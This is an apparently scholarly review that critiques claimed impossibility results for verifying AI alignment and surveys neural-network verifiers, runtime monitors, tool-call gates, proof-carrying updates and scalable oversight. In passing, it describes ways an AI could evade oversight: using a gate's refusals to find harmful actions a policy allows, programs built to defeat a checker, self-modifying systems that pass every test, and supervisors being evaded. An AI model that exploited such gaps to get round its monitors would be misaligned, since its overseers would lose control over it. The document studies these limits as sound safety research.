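The semantic barrier is the claim that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For Turing-complete systems, this follows from Rice's theorem. For ReLU networks, Agarwal cites a theorem by Katz and colleagues and claims that any non-trivial alignment property is hard to verify, but the theorem shows only that some properties are. Others are easy to verify, such as whether a network outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0, which can be checked by running it once.

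According to the statistical barrier, a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Such a verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may give the same outputs on all of them. Since the verifier cannot then tell the two systems apart, it must reject both to be sound. This argument is correct for a verifier that has access only to outputs, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can distinguish the two by reading their parameters.

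In the paper's main example, each system takes a number x from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal notes that tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. But a verifier that can read θ needs no tests, and a verifier that cannot read θ only has to run the system on 0.05 and certify it if the output is 1. The second verifier is sound, and the only aligned system it misses is the one with θ = 0.05.

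Agarwal also argues that the barriers are independent, so the statistical one would remain even if P equalled NP. But in that case an algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and decide in polynomial time whether any input in an infinite range produces a forbidden output. The algorithm would be a sound, complete and tractable verifier for that property.

An experiment in the paper also shows that a verifier does not have to test inputs one by one. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which takes limits on a network's inputs and calculates guaranteed limits on the output of each unit in turn. It certified a region that covers 49% of the square and contains infinitely many inputs, but it could not certify any of the larger regions. Agarwal attributes this failure to the statistical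 barrier. More likely, the calculated limits were too loose, or the network did not have the property everywhere in the square. An exact check would be easy, because 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network's output is linear within each one.

The argument shows only that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier is right about every ReLU network. This worst-case result does not support Agarwal's broader conclusion that people could not know, even in principle, that an AI system is aligned over open-ended inputs.

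### Yao's "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Part of the argument is a polynomial-time reduction from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning true for every setting of its variables. Given a formula with m variables, the reduction builds a policy that reads m bits and acts safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology, so verifying perfect safety is co-NP-complete.

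This proof is correct, but Yao applies it too broadly to systems that are allowed a small error rate. If the formula is not a tautology, the policy may be unsafe on only one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof works only for permitted error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. This hard range shrinks as the system grows, and from m = 30 onwards it no longer includes 10⁻⁹, a limit typical of high-stakes applications. Yao wrongly claims that this limit is in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. The proof covers it only for policies with at most 29 input bits, which have at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all.

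A different construction makes a limit of 10⁻⁹ hard to verify exactly. It starts with a policy that is unsafe on as many inputs as the limit allows and uses some of the remaining inputs to encode the formula, so the policy exceeds the limit if even one setting of the variables makes the formula false. But the verifier then has to distinguish error rates that differ by a single input in 2ᵐ, a difference that would hardly matter to a regulator. Without the need for exactness, about three billion random tests with no failures give 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹.

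Yao also argues that the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting would have zero probability of being safe. A counterexample is a tiny network with output w × ReLU(x) + b for inputs x from 0 to 1, where an output is safe if it is positive. Every setting with w between −1 and 1 and b between 2 and 3 is safe, and these settings form a rectangle with an area of 2. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always take a policy below the required safety margin, which is false if the policy already exceeds that margin.

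A simulation that Yao presents as support also suggests that safe settings are rare rather than of measure zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold.

### Worst cases and trained networks

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann cites the results of Katz, Bergsträßer, Agarwal and Yao to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, but grants that they are "general worst-case results". He also cites the difficulty of model checking, a method of verifying hardware and software designs. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Yet as Yao notes, engineers have used it successfully for decades.

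Yao argues that the worst case matters more for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for the rare situations in which safety rules fail. This is a good reason to require safety on every input. But the hardness results concern the worst network that a verifier might receive, and searching for loopholes does not make a system's own weights harder to analyse. Someone would have to choose weights that are hard to analyse. Reductions from cryptographic problems can make typical cases hard too.

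The annual verification competition gives some evidence of how hard networks are to verify in practice. The winner in July 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, according to Ladner and colleagues. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108.

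The networks had from about 100 to 138 million parameters, and size alone did not make them intractable. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16. But each problem covered only one image, and was to determine whether any of a specified set of small changes to its pixels could alter the network's classification.

Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then applies softmax (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found the tightest limits on softmax that a verifier can calculate from limits on the attention scores alone, but they tested their method only on models for small images, such as handwritten digits. The competition included two image transformers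 with two or three layers and fewer than 77,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 problems about them.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. That result deserves caution, because the people who set the problems had removed most of those with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "safe" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave incorrect answers to ten problems elsewhere in the main track.

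The 94% success rate depends on which problems the organisers chose, and some contributors deliberately left out easy ones. Konstantin Kaulen got a better measure of how common hard cases are by running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six trained image classifiers before selecting problems for the competition. It failed to settle 2,994 of them (5%) within 1,000 seconds each. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. Kaulen had trained these networks with a method meant to make their robustness provable, so the share may be higher for ordinary networks.

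Many verifiers also idealise computers by reasoning about exact real numbers. Actual computers round their results, so a network may violate a property that a verifier has proved if its output is very close to the limit the property sets.

One set of problems in the competition used two networks that classify sentences, one to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and the other to recognise medical questions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662. But each network has only about 4,000 parameters and receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The tools do not verify the much larger language model that converts the sentences into numbers.

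## What can still be guaranteed, and at what cost

The undecidability proofs rule out a verifier that gives the right verdict, in finite time, on every program exactly as written, however long the program might run. Dropping any one of these demands makes some guarantee possible. Developers can restrict themselves to certain kinds of system, check only a limited part of a run, allow the verifier to return no verdict, require the builder to supply a proof, or intervene while the program runs.

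### Systems built from proven parts

Melo and colleagues argue that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, so they propose guaranteeing it only for models built in a particular way. Developers would start from a finite set of models and operations whose alignment they have proved, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many aligned systems that nobody has to verify afterwards.

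It can be hard to show that combining aligned parts preserves alignment. Halting is easy to preserve when parts run in sequence, because if two parts always finish, running one after the other also finishes. For alignment, suppose the judge, the program that approves or rejects each output, approves any bank transfer below $1,000. Two components that each transfer $900 both satisfy this judge, but together they exceed a daily limit of $1,500. Each way of combining parts therefore needs its own proof that it preserves alignment.

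Melo and colleagues also propose a filter for models that nobody has proved aligned. It works for any model that always halts, such as a feed-forward neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations. The judge examines each output the model produces. The system releases the output if the judge approves it, and otherwise substitutes a stock output that the judge does approve. The whole system is then aligned whatever the model computes, so nobody has to analyse the model's weights.

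The proof is short because it assumes a judge, a program that always finishes and correctly classifies every output. Developers have to write that program, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Their example is an easy one, a function that forces a classifier's output to lie between 0 and 1 so that people can read it as a probability. A judge of whether medical advice is harmless would be much harder to write, because it would have to predict what patients will do with the advice. The filter also takes computing time and makes the model less useful, and in the extreme case, a judge that approves only refusals would make any model aligned but useless.

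Running the model in a loop can undo the guarantee. Language models generate text until they produce an end marker, which might never come, so developers cut them off after a fixed number of tokens. But an AI agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results back in. This outer loop may run forever even though every call finishes, and a judge that examines one output at a time may approve every step in a sequence whose combined result it would have rejected.

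To ensure that an agent halts, Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter for the whole agent, or a built-in mechanism that eventually forces it into a final state it cannot leave. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to reach it.

They also overstate the case when they claim that halting makes alignment decidable. A program that halts on every input still has infinitely many possible inputs, and no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever emits a forbidden string. As with the industrial controllers, alignment becomes decidable if one fixed time limit applies to every run, but the system then abandons any task that takes longer. If a user can restart it with its saved notes, the runs together form a loop that the limit does not bound.

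### A limited horizon

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) limits the length of the run instead of the class of agents, because Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, with obedience, human access to the off switch, honesty and caution all weighted above its task. In a one-round model, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for human approval.

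Nayebi gives an upper limit on the probability that, over many rounds, the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans, and it grows with the number of rounds. The theorem gives each round's reward γ times the weight of the previous round's, and requires even the lowest-ranked safety objective to outweigh everything that could happen later. Unless the designer clips the rewards, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The limit then grows more than ninefold with every extra round. For ten rounds it is over 387 million times as high as for one, so the errors would have to be minute for the limit to guarantee anything.

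These results assume that the agent keeps its objectives. Because an attacker might overwrite them, Nayebi also considers verifying an arbitrary agent after a hack, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent will ever act catastrophically. Given a Turing machine P, the proof constructs an agent that performs one catastrophic action if P halts and otherwise idles. Nayebi defines corrigibility to include pursuing the task, so the proof needs an environment where idling is as good as any other action. The reduction from halting is then sound, although Nayebi, like Melo and colleagues, describes it in the surrounding text as a reduction *to* halting.

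In the post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi says the result may be folklore but reports not finding it written down. Alfonseca and colleagues had already published nearly the same construction under the name HaltHarm.

A corollary extends the result to agents that can consult an oversight protocol, but it misclassifies the dangerous agents. If the protocol is an ordinary algorithm, the corollary places the set of dangerous agents in co-RE. But that set is in RE, because one can confirm that an agent is dangerous by finding a catastrophic run. If it were also in co-RE, it would be decidable, which Nayebi has just ruled out. The proof actually places the safe agents in co-RE.

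Nayebi then describes a "decidable island". An agent counts as safe for H steps if its probability of catastrophe within those steps is exactly zero. According to the paper, a randomized algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. It runs the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated probability of catastrophe is below 1/4. An agent with a 10% chance of catastrophe will usually pass this test, although it is not safe by the paper's definition.

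More samples would not distinguish a zero probability of catastrophe from a small one. Suppose an agent tosses m coins to set the m variables of a logical formula, and acts catastrophically if the formula comes out true. Its probability of catastrophe is zero exactly when no setting makes the formula true. A fast test for zero would therefore solve an NP-complete problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible even for algorithms that toss coins. An exact check can go through every sequence of tosses, so the question is decidable, but the number of sequences doubles with each additional toss. Sampling can quickly separate agents that never fail from agents that fail often.

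Nayebi also promises privacy through a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier of a claim without revealing anything else, and concludes that developers would not have to disclose their model's weights. But in the protocol the paper describes, the developer sends no messages and the verifier runs the test alone, so the verifier must already have the agent, or at least be able to run it.

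Nayebi advises verifying an agent over a short horizon, letting it run, and verifying it again. If each check were exact and covered every possible input, this would work for as long as the checks continued, except against harm that becomes unavoidable in one period and happens in a later one. If the checks only sample the inputs, they can miss small risks, which accumulate. An undetected 1% risk of catastrophe in each period would become a risk of about 63% over 100 periods.

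### Analysers that may answer "unknown"

A sound analyser can always finish if it may output "unknown". Analysers usually replace exact values with simpler descriptions. For example, suppose a program reads a whole number n and emits the forbidden string if n × (n + 1) is odd. An analyser that tracks only the range of each number cannot rule this out and outputs "unknown". One that handles even and odd n separately finds that the product is always even and certifies the program.

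Termination provers, which try to show that a program always stops, look for a quantity that is never negative and falls by at least one on each pass through a loop. Such a quantity cannot fall forever, so the loop must end. In the 2000s Microsoft researchers used a tool based on this idea to check Windows device drivers for endless loops. The tool can fail to find a suitable quantity even when the loop ends.

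*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes a checker that searches for evidence of safety up to a fixed limit, outputs "yes" only if it finds some, and otherwise outputs "no". The "yes" is reliable, but the "no" means only that the search found nothing within the limit. A regulator who read it as "unsafe" would be drawing a conclusion that the search doesn't support.

Pérez-Acle tested sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. The methods certified 98.2% as safe and made no errors. The rate is high partly because the programs are simple, and any program without a forbidden instruction is trivially safe. For the requirement that published output must not depend on a secret, the methods certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

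Crude methods certify a smaller share of safe systems as the systems grow. In a separate experiment on small finite models, Pérez-Acle used a check that certifies a model only if no forbidden act appears anywhere in it. It certified 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. These models can be checked exactly, so the check missed safe models because it was crude, not because the problem is undecidable. The busy beaver collaboration reduced such losses by running many different deciders one after another.

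As Pérez-Acle points out, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one. It doesn't have to classify every program. The Linux kernel uses this approach for small extension programs called eBPF programs, and its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. A programmer whose safe program is refused can rewrite it in a form the verifier accepts.

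Rewriting a neural network is harder, because nobody wrote its weights by hand. Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, as Kaulen did with image classifiers. But they have to do this from the start, and the network may perform somewhat worse.

### Proofs supplied by the builder

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, a developer sends a program together with a proof that it is safe. The recipient checks the proof mechanically and runs the program only if the proof is correct. The recipient therefore does not have to find a proof, which is usually much harder than checking one.

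This doesn't enlarge the set of programs that people can certify in principle, but it can save the verifier a great deal of time, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The builder has to produce the proof, which can take years of work. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, and the tools for it took researchers roughly 20 person-years. They published the result in 2009. Proofs for simpler policies can take almost no effort. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), notes that compilers for some programming languages can produce them automatically.

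AI is making proofs easier to write. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 2,000 times as many lines as the seL4 kernel. The Gemini-based system wrote Lean proofs about six-state Turing machines, which are tiny programs. Even a more capable prover can succeed only if the program has a proof of reasonable length.

Stating the right theorem matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Karazoupis's misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture passed every proof checker, and a builder who chooses what to prove could pick a similarly empty safety claim. The recipient should therefore write the specification and leave only the proof to the builder. The specification for an operating system kernel describes how the kernel should respond to each call, but nobody has a comparable specification for harmless conversation.

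Pérez-Acle suggests wording requirements so that a finite record can establish compliance, as with "publishes a signed attestation before acting." A builder can always demonstrate compliance with this requirement by supplying the record of a run up to the signature. But the program can still do harm after publishing the attestation, so such requirements can supplement a ban on harm but not replace it.

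### Stopping a program before it does harm

A monitor watches a program run and stops it when it is about to break a rule. The tripwire that halts a machine just before it calls HarmHumans() is a monitor. It avoids the impossibility proof because it doesn't classify the program in advance. Schneider worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. Since a monitor sees only what the program has done so far, a policy must meet three conditions:

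- It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after finitely many steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. An example is "send no message after reading a file". A monitor for this policy needs only two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message.

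Secrecy fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different. "Every user eventually gets access" fails the third, because a user who has waited a year may still get access tomorrow. Adding a deadline in seconds turns this requirement into a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the program. A monitor can enforce a deadline measured in program steps by stopping the program before it reaches that step, but the waiting user still doesn't get access.

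*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that an analyser that must give an exact verdict before the program runs can enforce only decidable policies. Monitors can enforce some undecidable policies, but only those in co-RE, the class for which a search can eventually confirm that a program breaks the policy. This limit holds because, if a monitor can recognise every violation as it is about to happen, a tester can find one by searching through all possible runs. A monitor can enforce the never-harm property, which is in co-RE, even though no verifier can decide it.

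To enforce a policy, a monitor must be able to act in time to prevent a violation, which membership in co-RE does not guarantee. Hamlen and colleagues consider a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The policy requires these announcements to be true. If the first program uses the resource again, the violation is obvious, but by then two programs are using it at once. To block the false announcement, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

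Changing a program before it runs can enforce policies outside co-RE. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and programs must behave exactly as they would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy, because doing so requires comparing two endless runs. But a tool can alter every program so that any listing of the folder omits the file. Programs that ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so nobody has to determine which programs would have leaked the secret.

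Schneider points out that these guarantees hold only if the monitored program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that a rule about sending messages works only if the designer has identified every way of sending one. Monitoring also slows the program down, and stopping it partway through a task may leave things worse than if it had never started.

### Gates on AI agents

Developers now apply the same idea to AI agents by putting a gate between the agent and its tools. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs to keep a running total for each one. To enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", it only needs to remember whether the user has revoked access. The gate can enforce both rules exactly without analysing the agent, even if the agent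 is an enormous neural network.

A gate cannot ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate allows the payment, it cannot undo that payment, and if it blocks the payment, it may block an agent that would have complied.

Other rules depend on the meaning of a text. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", the gate needs a judge that recognises personal data, and such judges make mistakes. Ray shows that, under fixed conditions, the information available to the gate sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions for each rate of missed violations. Developers can calibrate the judge on past examples to limit the misses, but sometimes the only way to meet the limit is to block everything. The calibration also fails if an attacker rewords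 messages so that they no longer resemble the examples. Blocking an action may change what the agent tries next, so records of an agent without a gate can be a poor guide to its behaviour with one.

Someone also has to write the rules. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts work. The system then checks every tool call against the policy and reports each refusal to the agent so it can correct itself. This saves users from approving actions one by one, but the guarantee is only as good as the policy. An agent with bad aims could also use the refusals to search for a harmful action that the policy allows.

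*NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into gates for tool calls and leaves out policies about what an agent may say. That is reasonable for an agent that edits files, but a superintelligence could still do harm by persuading people.

### Precedents from computer security

Security researchers have worked with undecidable problems for half a century. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied systems that record permissions in a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table under certain conditions. For example, a file's owner may give another user the right to read it. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could give someone a particular right they should not have.

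They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of this kind. Their reduction makes the table imitate a Turing machine. Each square of the tape becomes an entry in the table, rights record the symbols and the machine's state, and each command carries out one step. The forbidden right appears if and only if the machine reaches its final state.

Researchers responded by restricting the commands. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published an algorithm for a simpler scheme, in which users can only take rights from one another or grant them in fixed ways. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the system. But the simpler scheme cannot express every policy that an organisation might want.

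This precedent applies well to the permissions around an AI system, because developers choose which files, accounts and tools an agent can reach, and they can choose rules that an algorithm can analyse. It applies less well to the agent itself, because training, rather than a designer, determines how a neural network turns inputs into outputs.

The precedent for detecting bad programs is virus detection, which Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s cannot be perfect. Given any supposed detector, one can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the output is "not a virus". Companies nevertheless built an industry on imperfect scanners. These look for pieces of code from known viruses, and the companies add code from new viruses as they receive samples.

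Antivirus scanning can work even if a new virus infects some computers first, because a company can clean them, restore their files and send the sample to everyone else. If a single failure of an AI system could be catastrophic, we might have no chance to learn from it. Scanning also relies on new attacks resembling old ones, and nobody has a collection of catastrophic AI systems to compare a new model with.

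Sound and unsound checks differ most when the author of the code is an adversary. A virus scanner lets a program run unless it finds something wrong, so an attacker can keep changing a virus until the scanner misses it. A sound analyser refuses any program that it cannot certify, including some safe ones, which inconveniences honest authors but doesn't help an attacker. To get a harmful program through, the attacker has to find an error in the analyser or a kind of harm that its definition of safety omits. Developers can unintentionally create a similar problem if they keep training a model until it passes an unsound check, because they may be selecting for whatever the check misses.

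A checker's success rate on ordinary programs does not predict how it will do on programs written to defeat it. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to do harm within a time limit if and only if that checker approved it. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at all eight limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

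A program can carry out this attack only if it has room to run a copy of the checker. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must therefore use more than roughly m bits itself. About twice that much would be enough in principle. The checker could run the program while counting to 2ᵐ steps, by which time the program must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. But at a billion steps per second, this could take thousands of times the age of the universe even for a program with 100 bits of memory.

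## Arguments that the limit returns with self-modification and AI overseers

Developers can get guarantees by making concessions, for example by restricting the range of systems they build or by not demanding a verdict on every program. In a paper on the unverifiability of AGI alignment, Gumbau Mezquita argues that the limit returns after each concession. On this view, a system is hard to verify because of its expressivity, the range of computations it can carry out, and a useful general AI needs that expressivity. Gumbau Mezquita applies the idea to finite hardware, systems that rewrite themselves and AI systems that supervise one another.

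### Every finite computer at once

Real computers have finite memory, so exhaustive search could in principle verify any one of them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single fixed machine and for the halting models of Melo and colleagues. The objection is that a certificate for one machine does not cover the next. A guarantee for all possible finite hardware would conflict with a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

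The theorem concerns sentences of first-order logic, such as "every element has a larger one", which may be true in some structures and false in others. No algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof takes a Turing machine T that starts on a blank tape and writes a sentence φ describing a complete record of a halting run. The elements of the structure form a line 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a last element, and they stand both for moments in time and for squares of the tape. Relations between them record T's state at each moment, the square it is reading and the symbol on every square. The sentence φ requires that:

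1. at moment 0, T is in its starting state, reads square 0 and has a blank tape;
2. from each moment to the next, T's state, its position and the symbol it writes follow its rules;
3. every square that T is not reading keeps its symbol;
4. at some moment, T is in its halting state.

If T stops after 500 steps, a line of 501 elements can hold the whole record, and φ is true there. If T runs forever, no finite line contains a halting moment. So "not φ" is true in all finite structures if and only if T runs forever. This is a many-one reduction from looping. If a sentence fails in some finite structure, a search through the finite structures will eventually find a counterexample. Truth in all finite structures is therefore co-RE-complete, like the never-harm property.

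A company that deploys an AI system needs a result only about the computers it uses, not about all finite structures. If it later doubles their memory, it can ask for a new certificate. But exhaustive search is infeasible even for one real computer, so a proof that covers every size at once would be valuable.

Computer scientists do find such proofs, in a field called parameterised verification. Suppose n computers in a ring pass around a single token, and a computer may write to a shared file only while it holds the token. The ring starts with one token, and passing it on neither creates nor destroys a token, so no two computers ever write at the same time. This proof holds for every n, including rings far too large to check by search.

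Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can settle such questions for every family of systems, even when each member of the family is finite. For example, let the nth member simulate T for n steps and emit the forbidden string if T has stopped by then. All the members are safe exactly if T runs forever. But a developer only has to prove something about the family they designed, as with the ring.

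Gumbau Mezquita reaches a stronger conclusion by dividing all verification strategies into two kinds. Those that cover an unbounded domain are limited by Rice's and Gödel's theorems, and those that cover a bounded one either fail to generalise or are limited by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The division is exhaustive, but the argument assumes that a verifier must be complete. The ring proof is infallible and covers an unbounded domain, but it is not a method for all systems.

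### Rice's theorem one level up

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule, an algorithm that takes the text of one version of a program and outputs the text of the next. Let P be a behavioural property that the silent program lacks, such as "gives an approved answer on every input". The main theorem applies to update rules that meet three conditions:

- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.
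- The silent program's successor also lacks P.
- At least one program that has P has a successor that lacks it.

For any such rule, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status (the program and its successor both have P or both lack it).

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that the update preserves a program's status. The condition about identical behaviour makes this a behavioural property. The silent program has the property, because it lacks P before and after the update, and a program that loses P does not. The property is therefore non-trivial and undecidable. Because the silent program has the property, no procedure can even confirm it in every program that has it.

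The theorem is correct, but an important corollary does not follow. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell, for a program already known to have P, whether its next version will have P. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, P is "gives an output on every input", and the updated program behaves as before on input 0 and loops on every other input. Every program that has P loses it in the update, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about all of them. The undecidable question in this example is whether the *current* version has P, which the corollary takes as known.

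Other update rules do create the difficulty that the corollary describes. Let A(T, x) be a program that prints a greeting and stops, carrying the texts of T and x as unused data, and suppose the update replaces it with the wrapper W(T, x). Every A(T, x) is provably safe, but its successor is safe if and only if T runs forever on x.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and equates such systems with narrow AI. The conclusion is false even under the theorem's conditions. Let P be "outputs a whole number on every input". Whatever its input, each new version runs the old one on input 0 and outputs one more than the result, or loops forever if the result is 0. The silent program's successor is silent, and the program that outputs 0 loses P when updated, so the rule meets all three conditions. A system that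 starts by outputting 1 outputs 2, 3, 4 and so on after successive updates. Its behaviour changes with every update, but induction on the number of updates proves that it never loses P.

A more practical case is a chess program that revises its strategy every night but always passes its moves through the same legality check. A single proof that the check allows only legal moves covers every version of the program, however many times the strategy changes.

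The theorem also does not apply to rules that never make a safe program unsafe, because the last condition excludes them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

### Updates that come with a proof

A less restrictive design lets the system propose any change to itself, but a gate with a proof checker installs a new version only if it comes with a correct proof, in a sound proof system F, that it never performs the forbidden act. This applies proof-carrying code to self-modification. If the first version is safe, all later ones are too, however many updates there are. The theorem does not rule out this design, because the gate can reject a safe update that lacks a proof.

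Gumbau Mezquita makes three objections to this design. One is that the gate will reject legitimate changes whose proofs are too complex. That is true, and it could be a serious drawback for neural networks, because nobody knows how to state what their safety consists of, let alone prove it.

The other two are weaker. Gumbau Mezquita warns of an "uncertified window" if a new version starts work before the verifier has finished, and of a loss of availability if the system stops to wait. But the old version can keep working until the gate has checked the new one, so only the improvement is delayed. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that nothing guarantees the repeated checks are correct. But the proof checker is the part that has to be correct, and it stays the same when the system changes. People have formally verified such checkers, including two of those that accepted the proof of the Riemann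 hypothesis.

The problem is harder if the system may also replace the gate. The old gate then needs a proof that the new one will approve only safe versions. If both gates rely on F, F has to prove that every program it proves safe is safe. When a program plainly does harm, F can prove this by writing out the program's run, so F could also prove that it never proves the program safe. Because an inconsistent system proves everything, F would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

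Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb. A gate can approve a successor that relies on a weaker proof system, but then each gate can prove less than the one before. Developers can avoid the obstacle by not letting the system change its gate, though this also prevents the system from improving it. They can then reason about the gate themselves by assuming that F is sound, as anyone who accepts certificates in F already does.

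### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers who cannot get proofs will rely on tests, and Gumbau Mezquita shows how a changing system can pass all of them. In round t, testers try the inputs from 0 to t. Version t gives the right output on those inputs and a wrong one on every other input, so it passes every test in its round but would fail on input t + 1. A similar construction defeats any tester who fixes a finite set of inputs for each round in advance.

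The paper extends this conclusion to all verifiers, arguing that a procedure that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a program's behaviour. Like Agarwal's statistical barrier, this argument does not account for verifiers that read the program. Version t is a table of right answers followed by a wrong default answer, which is easy to see in its text. It fails on every input outside the table, so even a tester who saw only outputs would probably catch it by drawing a few inputs at random from a much larger range after the version was fixed. Gumbau Mezquita also constructs a version that fails on a single input, which is far harder to catch by testing.

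### Who checks the overseer

In scalable oversight, people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, often with help from other AI systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such arrangement can provide a guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits sees only part of that system's behaviour, so the system can evade it. A supervisor strong enough to audit a general AI must be Turing-complete and is therefore, according to the paper, a general AI itself. It then needs its own supervisor, and however many supervisors are added, the last one remains unverified.

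Turing-completeness requires much less than general intelligence, since almost any programming language has it. A supervisor may not even need to be Turing-complete. A proof checker, for example, reads a finite proof and stops, and it can accept proofs it could not have found. The theorem about towers also assumes that each supervisor modifies itself under a rule that can stop it from working correctly, but developers could prevent the supervisor from modifying itself.

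In an interactive proof, a verifier with polynomial time and a source of random numbers questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, while a dishonest one has only a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. The blog Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) mentions in passing that the problems a verifier can check this way are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

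These problems include whether a program with m bits of memory will ever do harm. Exhaustive search could take about 2ᵐ steps, but a verifier could check a prover's claim of safety in a number of steps polynomial in m. The prover may still need an astronomical amount of time, but the result shows that an overseer need not be as powerful as the system it checks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei drew on this result in 2018 when they proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. With perfect play, a polynomial-time judge could settle any question in PSPACE. According to Gumbau Mezquita, the tower argument defeats debate, among other schemes.

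The argument also requires more of the overseer than is necessary. An overseer that may refuse what it cannot certify, or block actions as a monitor does, need not judge every possible system correctly. To show that it never approves anything harmful, its developers need a proof about only one fixed program, the overseer itself.

Gumbau Mezquita is right that every chain of checks ends in something people accept without a further check. In the proof of the fifth busy beaver value, they accepted the proof assistant and a 121-line file. If the last check is a large neural network judging another's behaviour, nobody has a proof that it judges correctly, and adding more networks to check it would not provide one.

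### Soundness, completeness and tractability

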